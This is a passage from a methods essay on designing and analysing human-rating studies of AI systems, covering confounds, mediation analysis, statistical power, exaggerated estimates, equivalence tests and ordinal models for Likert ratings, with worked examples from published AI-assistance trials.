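|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.58 | 3.94 |
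| Physician | 2.76 | 3.12 |

The chatbot's text scored 0.82 points higher under either label, and the physician label added 0.36 points to either text. Ratings of empathy, quality and liking followed a similar pattern.

The label result is less secure than the text result. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed 1,454, partly because they excluded anyone who could not correctly name the stated author. That left 978 people who had been told "physician" and 476 who had been told "chatbot". If equal numbers started in each group, about 79% of the physician group and 38% of the chatbot group remained. People who notice and remember that a chatbot wrote something may have stronger views about chatbots than people who don't, so the two label groups may no longer be comparable. The groups based on who actually wrote the text stayed nearly equal, at 721 and 733.

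The texts also still differ in several ways at once, because the team reused the original answers without matching their length. Trained coders found more reassurance, validation and structure in the chatbot's answers, and judged the physicians' answers much more rushed. Those features could explain the higher ratings, but a 52-word answer has less room for reassurance and is more likely to seem rushed.

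A stricter test of labels uses identical text. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers attached human or AI labels at random. People rated the replies with human labels as more empathetic. But labels do not affect every outcome. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports on a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change the persuasiveness of messages about public policy, even though most participants believed the labels.

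### What a self-report of thinking measures

Even when researchers know which part of a package changed the ratings, the ratings may not measure the thing they are making a claim about. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) asked 40 people to write a short argument and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT. Afterwards everyone rated four statements about their mental engagement from 1 to 5. The ChatGPT group averaged 2.95 and the other group 4.19 (F(1,38) = 19.2, p < 0.001). With two groups, F is the square of the t from an ordinary t-test, so t is about 4.4. The gap is 1.4 standard deviations, twice the size of the invented team's trust result.

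There is little reason to doubt that the groups answered differently, but it is harder to tell what their answers mean. One of the four statements was "I put effort into thinking through the problem myself." Someone who has just used ChatGPT, with the researcher's permission, has an obvious reason to rate this statement lower, whatever the quality of their thinking. The score is an average of four items, so a two-point gap on this item alone would account for 0.5 of the 1.24-point difference. The results include only the average, so readers can't check how much this item contributed.

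The paper reports that the four items were consistent with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88), but this does not show that they measure thinking. If using ChatGPT lowers all four answers for any reason, they will tend to rise and fall together across the whole sample.

The experiment is good evidence that people who can use ChatGPT report engaging less when they write an essay. It does not show that they reasoned worse or learned less, and it cannot show that they became lazy thinkers. Georgiou accepts that self-reports may miss the depth of engagement and suggests adding behavioural and brain measures, such as the brain recordings used in an earlier study of essay writers.

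*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) warns more generally against using ratings in place of measures of performance. People tend to judge fluent text as truer, and a good overall impression affects their ratings of specific qualities. Yet 9 of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used ratings to assess whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

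Testing people directly is more work but gives a clearer answer. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people wrote one program themselves and another with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and timed how long people took to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written themselves and 80% in the code written with the model, and they were faster on their own code. This loss of understanding was moderate, and about half of the participants had not noticed it, since 18 of the 33 who rated their understanding gave both programs the same rating.

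### Twenty-one possible reasons for a slowdown

People can even be wrong about the direction of an effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

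The random draw supports the claim that access to AI caused the slowdown, but it says nothing about the reason. The researchers therefore listed 21 candidate factors and examined screen recordings, interviews and subsets of the tasks for each:

- They found evidence for 5, including the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of the projects, and the unreliability of the AI's code.
- They found mixed, unclear or no evidence for 10, including time spent waiting for the AI and overuse of it because of the experiment.
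- They found evidence against 6, including outdated models and an unfamiliar programming environment.

These findings are much weaker than the main result. For example, the slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew better, but nobody assigned familiarity at random, and familiar tasks may differ from others in many ways. Becker and colleagues call the evidence speculative and say that the trial lacked the statistical power for so many comparisons. Their list is still a better model for the invented team than a single favoured explanation, because it shows which explanations they considered and which they could not rule out.

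The 19% applies to tools from February to June 2025 and should not be quoted as current. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a newer trial with 57 developers. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, AI reduced the time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it reduced the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

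METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Random assignment can't correct for this because it applies only to the people and tasks that enter the study. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

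### Mediation analysis and its main assumption

Researchers often try to identify a mechanism by statistics alone, using data from a study that they have already run. A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause is supposed to act on an outcome. In the invented team's explanation, stated uncertainty raises perceived honesty, which in turn raises trust, so perceived honesty is the mediator. A **mediation analysis** fits two equations:

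M = i₁ + aT + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + e₂

T is 1 for people who used the uncertain version and 0 for the others, M is a person's honesty rating, and Y is their trust rating. The terms i₁ and i₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ are everything else that affects the two ratings. The coefficient a is the effect of the version on the honesty rating, and b is the change in trust that goes with one more point of honesty among people who used the same version. Their product, ab, is the indirect effect, the part of the version's effect on trust that supposedly passes through perceived honesty. The rest is the direct effect, c′, and in this linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect on trust.

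The team assigned T at random, so it can estimate a and the total effect without bias. But it did not assign M, how honest the assistant seemed to each person, and whatever influenced that judgement may also have influenced their trust. The estimate of b is causal only if trust does not affect perceived honesty and, among people with the same version, nothing else affects both ratings.

In rating studies this assumption is hard to believe, because some people give higher ratings than others. Suppose that perceived honesty has no effect on trust, but that this difference between people produces a correlation of 0.4 between the two ratings within each version. If both ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, the estimate of b will be about 0.4 even though the true value is zero. Suppose also that the uncertain version scored 0.56 points higher on honesty, which would give the p-value of 0.21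 in the example. The indirect effect is then 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.22 points, and the team would report that honesty explains 23% of the 0.97-point rise in trust, when it explains none. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

Bullock, Green and Ha made this criticism in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (2010). They also stressed that effects differ between people, which can mislead even when b is unbiased. For example, uncertainty statements might raise perceived honesty by one point for half of the users, whose trust doesn't depend on honesty. For the other half, trust rises by one point for each point of perceived honesty, but the statements don't change how honest they find the assistant. The averages of a and b are both 0.5, so the analysis gives an indirect effect of 0.25, even though the statements don't raise any user's trust by making the assistant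 seem more honest.

*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) states the required assumption formally and offers a way to test how much the result depends on it. Researchers vary the correlation between e₁ and e₂, which an ordinary analysis takes to be zero, and find the value at which the indirect effect disappears. In the example, that value is 0.4. Readers can then judge whether a correlation that large is plausible. Here it is, because general generosity could easily produce it between two 7-point items on the same questionnaire. *That's a Lot to Process!* (Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues, 2022) finds that psychologists often run such models without stating or defending the assumptions.

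In the study of planted errors, people took 21.7% less time per error in their own code than in the model's code (p = 0.043). When Oertel and colleagues added people's ratings of their understanding to the analysis, the difference fell to 15.0% and was no longer significant (p = 0.273). They suggest that the likely causes are the smaller data set and "partial mediation" through the ratings. This change is poor evidence that understanding is part of the mechanism, though it may well be, because the second analysis also left out two participants, one of the three kinds of code and several other variables. Also, a person who found one of the tasks easy would probably rate their understanding of it higher and find its errors faster.

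### Changing the mediator

If the problem is that people's honesty ratings are not randomly assigned, the team can try to change perceived honesty directly. It could tell a random half of its users that reviewers had found the assistant quick to admit mistakes, and give the other half a neutral message of the same length. If perceived honesty raises trust, the first group should trust the assistant more than the second, even when its answers don't include any statement of confidence.

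Bullock and colleagues point out that such an intervention must change only the intended mediator, and that this is difficult. A good review, for example, might also make the assistant seem more competent. The team should check that honesty ratings rise and competence ratings do not, though a small study could easily miss a change in competence.

The team can also test a situation in which its explanation predicts no effect. It could tell some users that the assistant assesses its confidence in each answer, and tell others that the website adds the statements of doubt automatically, regardless of the answer. Both groups would read identical text. The rise in trust should largely vanish in the second group if people trust the assistant for honestly admitting doubt, but remain if they just like the cautious tone.

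### The running example as a two-by-two experiment

The team first needs a study that separates the effect of stated uncertainty from that of length. In a two-by-two experiment, it would make four versions of the assistant, which give short or long answers, with or without statements of uncertainty. The long answers would have 40% more words than the short ones. Statements of uncertainty add words, so the team would have to trim other text from those versions, without removing useful facts, until their word counts match those of the versions of the same length without such statements. Before recruiting anyone, it should check that the counts match for each answer, not just on average.

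The original study compared only two of these four versions, the short one without uncertainty and the long one with it. Suppose that the first scores 4.0 for trust and the second 5.0, close to the difference that the team observed. At least five explanations are compatible with this:

| What raises trust | Short, plain | Short, uncertain | Long, plain | Long, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty alone | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
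| Length alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Each adds half | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Only the combination | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Either is enough | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The effect of uncertainty is the average of two differences, one between the short versions and one between the long versions. The effect of length is the average of the differences within the other two pairs. These two effects always add up to the difference that the original study measured, so that study could not separate them. The **interaction** is the effect of uncertainty in long answers minus its effect in short ones. It is zero in the first three rows, +1 in the fourth and −1 in the fifth.

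If the results look like the second row, the team's explanation is probably wrong, because people do not trust the assistant more when it states its uncertainty. If they look like the third row, the explanation is partly right, but the original study overstated the effect of uncertainty by a factor of two. The fourth row might mean that people value an admission of doubt only when the answer is long enough to give reasons for it. The fifth could mean that one sign of care is enough for most people, or that many had already given the highest rating they were willing to give. Stating uncertainty could also lower trust while length raises it by more, which would still have looked like a success in the original study.

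Politeness could explain even the result in the first row, which is the best one for the team, so the team would still need the test in which some users think the website adds the statements.

Using four versions does not make the two main effects less precise, because every participant contributes to both. With 40 people, ten per version, and the same standard deviation of 1.4, each main effect has a standard error of 0.44, as in the original study. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large. The team would need about 62 people per version, or 248 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of half a point, as in the third row, or an interaction of one point.

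The larger sample matters most if stating uncertainty seems to have no effect on trust. With 248 people, an estimate of zero would have a 95% interval of about ±0.35 points, narrow enough to rule out that stating uncertainty explains most of the original 0.97-point difference. With 40 people, the interval would be about ±0.9 points, and the team could not tell whether stating uncertainty explains none of the difference or nearly all of it.

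## What small samples do to positive and negative results

With 20 people per version, the hypothetical team would probably miss a real effect of ordinary size, because only a large observed difference would be statistically significant. For the same reason, if the team did get a significant result, its estimate would probably be too large.

### What determines power

Power depends on how many standard errors lie between the true effect and zero. With n people in each of two groups, the distance is

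d × √(n/2)

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. For a medium effect of 0.5 and 20 people per version, it is 0.5 × √10 = 1.58. The observed difference has to be at least 2.02 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 0.05 threshold. If the team repeated its study many times, the observed differences would scatter around 1.58 standard errors, and only 34% would pass 2.02.

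For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That requires n = 15.7/d² people per version, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 therefore needs 63 people per version, or 64 with a t-test, because the standard deviation has to be estimated from the data. Smaller effects need many more people because the formula squares d, so an effect of 0.2 needs 394 per version.

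Changing one quantity at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to the trust test | Power |
|---|---|
| None (20 people per version, true difference 0.7 points, standard deviation 1.4, threshold 0.05) | 34% |
| 40 people per version | 60% |
| True difference of 1.12 points | 69% |
| Standard deviation of 1.0 | 58% |
| Threshold of 0.01 | 14% |

To raise power, the team can recruit more people or reduce the spread of the ratings, for example by asking clearer questions. It can't choose the true difference, and a correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold, which reduces power. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (Faridani, 2024) estimates that doubling every sample in randomised trials from economics journals would raise power by only 7.2 percentage points on average, and recommends that funders pay for better measurement as well as more participants. That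 average probably includes many effects that are close to zero or already easy to detect. For a medium effect in a study as small as the team's, doubling the sample raises power by 26 points.

Language models might also reduce the number of human ratings that a study needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that a model rate every answer and people rate only some of them, and shows how to calculate how many ratings of each kind a study needs for a target power. The reduction depends on how well the model's ratings predict people's.

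### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

With 20 people per version, an observed effect must exceed 0.64 standard deviations, or about 0.90 points on the trust item, to be significant. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends reporting this minimum, called the critical effect size. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result overestimates its size more than threefold.

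Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of the problem. The **exaggeration ratio**, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The **Type S (sign) error rate** is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. For the team's design, and for one with 64 people per version, they are approximately:

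| True effect (standard deviations) | People per version | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 9% | 4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 34% | 1.7 | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 69% | 1.2 | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 64 | 20% | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 80% | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

In rating studies of this size, exaggerated estimates are therefore much more common than estimates with the wrong sign. The exaggeration comes from selective reporting. The average of all the estimates would be correct, but readers mostly hear about the significant ones.

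The team's observed difference of 0.97 points is just above the 0.90 minimum for significance. If the true difference were 0.28 points, significant estimates would average about 1.1 points, and if it were 0.70, they would average about 1.2. A significant estimate from a study of this size would therefore tend to be near one point whether the true effect was small or medium, so the observed difference does little to distinguish between them.

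Even a large sample can also be too small to measure a small effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier studies of sex ratios had mostly found differences of around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, significant estimates from this study would be eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

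Exaggerated estimates can also spoil the next study. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how researchers plan a follow-up around an inflated first result, recruit too few people, and then conclude that the effect failed to replicate. If the invented team planned a follow-up around its observed effect of 0.70 standard deviations, it would recruit 34 people per version and expect 80% power. The actual power would be 53% if the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations and 13% if it were 0.2.

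*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which Lakens co-wrote, argues that instead of using Gelman and Carlin's measures, researchers should test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size and report critical effect sizes or bias-adjusted estimates. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025), Lakens calls the idea of a sign error incoherent because it only removes the possibility that the true effect is exactly zero. Gelman replies on the same page that he still recommends using both measures regularly and that researchers should simulate a study before collecting data.

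The two sides agree that selecting significant results inflates estimates, but they differ on how best to warn people about it. In *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022), Mayo accepts that an observed value exaggerates when there is good evidence that the true value is smaller. The team has no such evidence about trust, so it can't say how inflated its own estimate is. It can report the critical effect size without guessing the true one, and that already gives readers most of the warning. The exaggeration ratio becomes more informative once earlier studies suggest a plausible range of effects.

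### How much power rating studies have

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a study of statistical power, begins with an example in which 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A study that asks 100 people has more than an 80% chance of finding a significant preference, but with 25 people the chance is about 30%. In the smaller study, at least 18 people (72%) have to choose B for the result to be significant, so any significant result for B overstates the preference. With 100 people, 61 votes for B are enough.

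Card and colleagues then collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology. In each comparison, people had rated a new system and the best existing one on Likert items. About 69% of the comparisons used 100 or fewer texts, and the most common number of ratings per text was three. A third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each text received, so the team could not calculate their power directly.

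It simulated them instead, using several large data sets to estimate how much ratings vary between texts and between people. With typical variation, three raters and 100 texts gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (1.2 points on a 7-point item). Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.3 points) took ten or more ratings per text. The data sets were a convenience sample, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere, but a small study would have adequate power to detect small differences only if its ratings varied much less than these.

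In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) examined 4,004 real comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, with about 600 ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to French, comparisons reliably reached significance only when the systems differed by at least 3.8 points, while the median difference was 1.2. They estimate that notably increasing power would take two to three times as many ratings.

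Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. Detecting a preference with 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the winner's share minus one half. A 60–40 preference therefore needs about 263 votes, and a 55–45 preference more than 1,000. The Arena data do not support Lee's claim that most comparisons need far more votes than researchers usually collect. Only 6 of the 34 pairs with at least 200 votes were 60–40 or closer, and those typically needed about 500. The median pair needed only 26. However, popular pairs may be unusually easy to separate.

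Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one worked example, the better model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a main study of 731 votes. But a pilot this small is a poor basis for choosing a sample size. Its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, and a true share of 70% would need only 66 votes.

Some recent studies of AI assistance report what they could have detected:

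- *It makes you think* (2025), on prompts that encourage critical thinking, had 12 people per condition. It would have had 80% power only for an effect of 1.2 standard deviations, and its questionnaires showed effects of 0.45 to 0.49.
- *Bloom* (2025), on a coaching system, had 54 participants and could reliably detect a difference between groups of 0.78 standard deviations or more.

Warnings about low power can be exaggerated. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a study with 30 people per condition has less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4. An ordinary t-test with that sample size has 33% power, so it would still miss the effect about two times in three.

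### Why a non-significant result does not show absence

The invented team observed a difference of 0.56 points in perceived honesty, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 1.46. People in general might therefore find the uncertain version slightly less honest, equally honest or much more honest.

*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) found no effect of ChatGPT in two rounds of a study, but warned that each round could easily have missed a small effect. The study also lacked a control group, a problem that a larger sample would not fix.

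Planning the sample size makes a non-significant result more informative. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions* compared methods meant to help chatbots understand what users are thinking. The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 37 people for one set of methods and 30 for another to have 80% power to detect weak agreement between participants, and they recruited 50 for each. When no strong preferences appeared, they had some basis for concluding that any differences were subtle. The study had less power to detect still weaker preferences, so it could not rule them out.

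#### A trial with nine successes

The difference between "no significant effect" and "no effect" matters especially when a study informs judgements about risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks within eight weeks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%; P = 0.759). The p-value is from a one-sided test of whether AI increased success, and is above 0.5 because the AI group did slightly worse.

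The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With 75 people per group, those rates would have produced about 30 successes with AI and 14 without, and the study would have had 90% power. Instead there were nine successes, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. When success is this rare, most participants reveal little about the difference between groups, because they would fail with or without AI. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, but it would have needed 13 in total, or 2.6 times the internet group's success rate, for the difference to be significant.

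Hong and colleagues estimate about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group to have 90% power to detect a doubling of that rate.

How strongly the trial counts against the predicted effect depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, which is a ratio of 2.25 and a rise of 15 percentage points. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The predicted ratio is inside this interval, so the trial is only weak evidence against it. A standard interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the trial is good evidence against the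 predicted 15-point rise.

One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. That was reasonable for anyone who had expected AI to enable a large share of novices to succeed. The result did not justify concluding that the AI models made no difference, and it does not carry over to newer models.

The individual tasks were easier than the whole sequence, so they provided more information. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was 68.8% against 55.3%, with a one-sided P of 0.059. But if AI had no effect and each task were equally likely to favour either group, at least four of the five would favour the AI group 19% of the time. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, although the same people attempted all of them.

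Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. They pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the model's assumptions there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range. The probability that it is above 1 is 85.5%. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the team chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, and the estimate relies on the assumption that results on one task are evidence about the others. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, reasonably says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect and shows signs of a small one.

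### Why power computed from the observed effect adds nothing

After a non-significant result, researchers often calculate their study's power to detect the effect they observed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which examined whether errors in AI forecasts had spread to human forecasters, reports 23% power at its observed effect. This figure only restates the p-value, so it doesn't explain why the result was not significant. The observed effect was 0.92 standard errors from zero, and any one-sided test with that result gives 23%. The study's 95% interval, from −0.027 to 0.073, is more useful because it gives the effect sizes that the data have not excluded.

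The invented team would have the same difficulty. Its p-value of 0.21 for honesty gives an "observed power" of 24%, and its p-value of 0.034 for trust gives 57%. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives about 50%, and higher p-values give less. A non-significant result therefore always makes the study look underpowered, even if the study was huge and the true effect is zero.

The same calculation gives false reassurance after a significant result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports power above 0.99 for the difference it observed between labels written by a language model and labels written by people. Power is that high because the observed difference was many standard errors from zero, which the test had already shown. Card and colleagues point out that a significant difference does not imply that the experiment had high power.

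Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating power after a study, but with an effect size from outside the data, such as earlier research. The team could reasonably say that it had 34% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, since that figure doesn't depend on what the team observed.

### Equivalence tests

To support a claim that two versions differ little, researchers need a test that can reject large differences. An **equivalence test** does this in three steps:

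1. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. Suppose the team chooses half a point on the honesty item.
2. They run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is above −0.5, and the other whether it is below 0.5.
3. If both tests are significant, they conclude that the true difference lies within the margin.

This method uses two one-sided tests, as Lakens did for a predicted range of 0.1 to 0.6 points, but with a range centred on zero. Both tests are significant at the 0.05 threshold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the range. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5% in one tail.

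The team's 90% interval for honesty runs from −0.19 to 1.31 points. It includes zero and extends well beyond 0.5, so the team has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 20 people per version, it could not have shown equivalence even if the two averages had been identical, because the interval would still have been about ±0.75 points. The team would need about 135 people per version to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference.

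The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 1.5 points, the team could declare the versions equivalent on honesty, but a difference of 1.3 points is more than a fifth of the distance from 1 to 7, and few designers would ignore it. The team should therefore base the margin on a judgement of the smallest difference that matters to users, rather than on what its sample can handle, and justify it before collecting data. Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* distinguishes this smallest effect of interest from the smallest effect that a given sample could find significant.

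A result can also be both significant and equivalent. In the large replication on hostile words, the researchers found a significant difference but judged it too small to be useful. An equivalence test with a suitable margin would formalize that judgement.

Often only one of the two tests matters for safety questions. Someone worried that AI helps novices needs to know whether the increase in their success is below some limit, but does not need to rule out that AI lowers it.

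## How to analyse Likert ratings when raters and answers repeat

The calculations so far assume that the steps between ratings are equal, so that a move from 3 to 4 counts as much as a move from 6 to 7, and that every rating is a separate piece of evidence. The first assumption is doubtful for any questionnaire but often does little harm. The second is reasonable in the invented study, where each person rated one conversation, but it fails when a few people each rate many answers. Most of the significant results can then be false.

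### Ratings as a coarse record of opinion

Answers to a Likert item are **ordinal**, meaning they have an order but no known distances between them. A trust rating of 6 is higher than a 5, but the data do not show whether the gap between them is as large as the gap between 2 and 3.

Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, shows with four imaginary people that a t-test can depend on the numbers researchers assign to the answers. Two pet owners are very satisfied and moderately satisfied with life, and two people without pets are moderately dissatisfied and very dissatisfied. Coding the four answers as 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives p = 0.106 in a t-test. Coding them as 0, 1, 1000 and 1002 keeps the same order but gives p < 0.001. A Mann–Whitney test uses only the order, so it gives p = 0.33 both times. Nobody would choose the second coding, but the equal steps in the first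 are also the researchers' choice.

The **ordered probit model** avoids that choice. It assumes that each person has a hidden opinion, which can take any value and follows a normal distribution across people. Thresholds cut the range of opinions into the response options. If the hidden opinions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of rating k is

P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

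Here τₖ is the threshold between options k and k + 1, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The second term is 0 for the lowest option, which has no threshold below it, and the first term is 1 for the highest option, which has none above it.

Suppose a 5-point item has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A person with a hidden opinion of 0.2 answers 3, and anyone above 1.5 answers 5. Opinions of two systems, A and B, both average 1, but their standard deviation is 1 for A and 2 for B. The share of people who answer 5 is 1 − Φ(0.5) = 31% for A and 1 − Φ(0.25) = 40% for B. The full results are:

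| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6% | 6.1% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 30.9% | 3.93 |
| System B | 10.6% | 12.1% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 40.1% | 3.67 |

A's average rating is 0.26 points higher, although the average hidden opinion is the same for both. People disagree more about B, so more of them have very low opinions and more have very high ones. The low opinions pull B's average rating down more than the high ones pull it up, because someone with an opinion of 4 has to give the same 5 as someone with an opinion of 2.

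With 20 people per system, a t-test would find this difference significant about 10% of the time, and with 200 per system, about 60% of the time. A larger study is therefore more likely to conclude, wrongly, that people think better of A. Average ratings can also reverse the order of average opinions. If the average opinion of B were 1.3, its average rating would be 3.85, still below A's. The problem disappears if both opinions average 0, the middle of the thresholds, because the effects at the two ends of the scale then cancel out and both systems have an average rating of exactly 3.

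Liddell and Kruschke (2018) demonstrate false alarms, missed effects and reversals of this kind in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They also looked at every article that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. All of those that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as if the steps between them were equal.

The same errors affect interactions, such as the one between uncertainty and length in the two-by-two experiment. Suppose the short, plain answers have a hidden mean of 0.5, and stating uncertainty and adding length each raise it by 1, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. With the thresholds above, stating uncertainty raises the average rating by 0.84 points in short answers but by only 0.50 in long ones, because many people already give the long answers a 5. The team could report that stating uncertainty matters less in long answers, although its effect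 on opinion is the same in both.

An ordinal model can correct these errors only if its assumptions suit the data. In the example of A and B, a basic ordered probit model that assumes the same spread for both systems would also wrongly favour A, so the researchers have to let the spread differ. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting ordinal models with free software.

#### The effect on power

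Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared the statistical power of ordinal models with that of the usual linear models, which treat the steps between ratings as equal. They fitted ordinal models to several sets of human ratings of computer-generated text, then used the results to simulate new studies comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. They analysed each simulated study with both kinds of model. The ordinal model had more power in every setting, and with 50 texts per system it had about as much power as the linear model with 100.

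That advantage is probably larger than most researchers would see. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis already had the right form. Each setting had only 100 simulated studies, so each power estimate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The smallest studies had only about a dozen raters, so part of the gap may come from how the two programs calculate p-values in small samples.

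### When averages and t-tests are adequate

Many researchers think the danger of using t-tests and similar methods on ratings is exaggerated. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, Norman (2010) defends these methods against reviewers who reject them because the sample is small, the data are not normally distributed, or the ratings are ordinal. A simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, also finds that such methods work well on ratings and have clear advantages over rank-based tests. They lose a little power compared with a continuous measurement, but a sample about 25% larger would make up for it.

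If that 25% also held in Howcroft and Rieser's settings, an ordinal model could reduce the number of ratings needed by at most a fifth, not by half, because no analysis of ratings can extract more information than the continuous opinions behind them contain. The two results come from different simulations. A researcher can check which is closer to a planned study by simulating that study with both analyses.

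Williams points out that a t-test's formal assumptions are about the distribution of the numbers, not equal steps between them. Ordinal ratings can meet these assumptions. If stating uncertainty changed nobody's rating, random assignment would give the invented team two groups with the same distribution of ratings, and a t-test would be significant in close to 5% of studies. A significant t-test is therefore reasonable evidence that the version affected the ratings in some way. The t-test is also the right test if the average rating itself matters, for example because an app shop ranks products by it, since System A would get the higher average.

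The critics are right when researchers draw conclusions about the opinions behind the ratings, and particularly when:

- many ratings are at one end of the item
- the conditions have clearly different spreads
- the claim depends on comparing the sizes of two differences, as an interaction does.

The trust ratings in the invented study have similar spreads, so if few people answered 1 or 7, the t-test and an ordinal model would probably lead to the same conclusion. The team can make this easy to check by publishing how many people chose each option.

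Defenders of t-tests often say, with some justification, that the tests are safer with a Likert scale, which combines several items, than with a single item. A sum of several items takes more values and is usually closer to a normal distribution, which helps a t-test in a small sample. But Williams notes that adding ordinal answers does not make the steps between them equal, and Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several items did not reduce the errors they describe. In the example of A and B, if people answered four items that all behaved like the one above, the expected averages would still be 3.93 and 3.67, but there would be less noise around them, so the t-test would detect the misleading difference more often.

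### Why 200 ratings can be worth only 30

Suppose the invented team runs another study in which 10 raters per version each rate 20 answers for trust, giving 200 ratings per version instead of 20. Some people are generous and others are harsh, so one person's ratings tend to be alike. Assume that any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3.

If each rating has variance σ² and each rater gives m ratings with correlation ρ, the variance of one rater's average is

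σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

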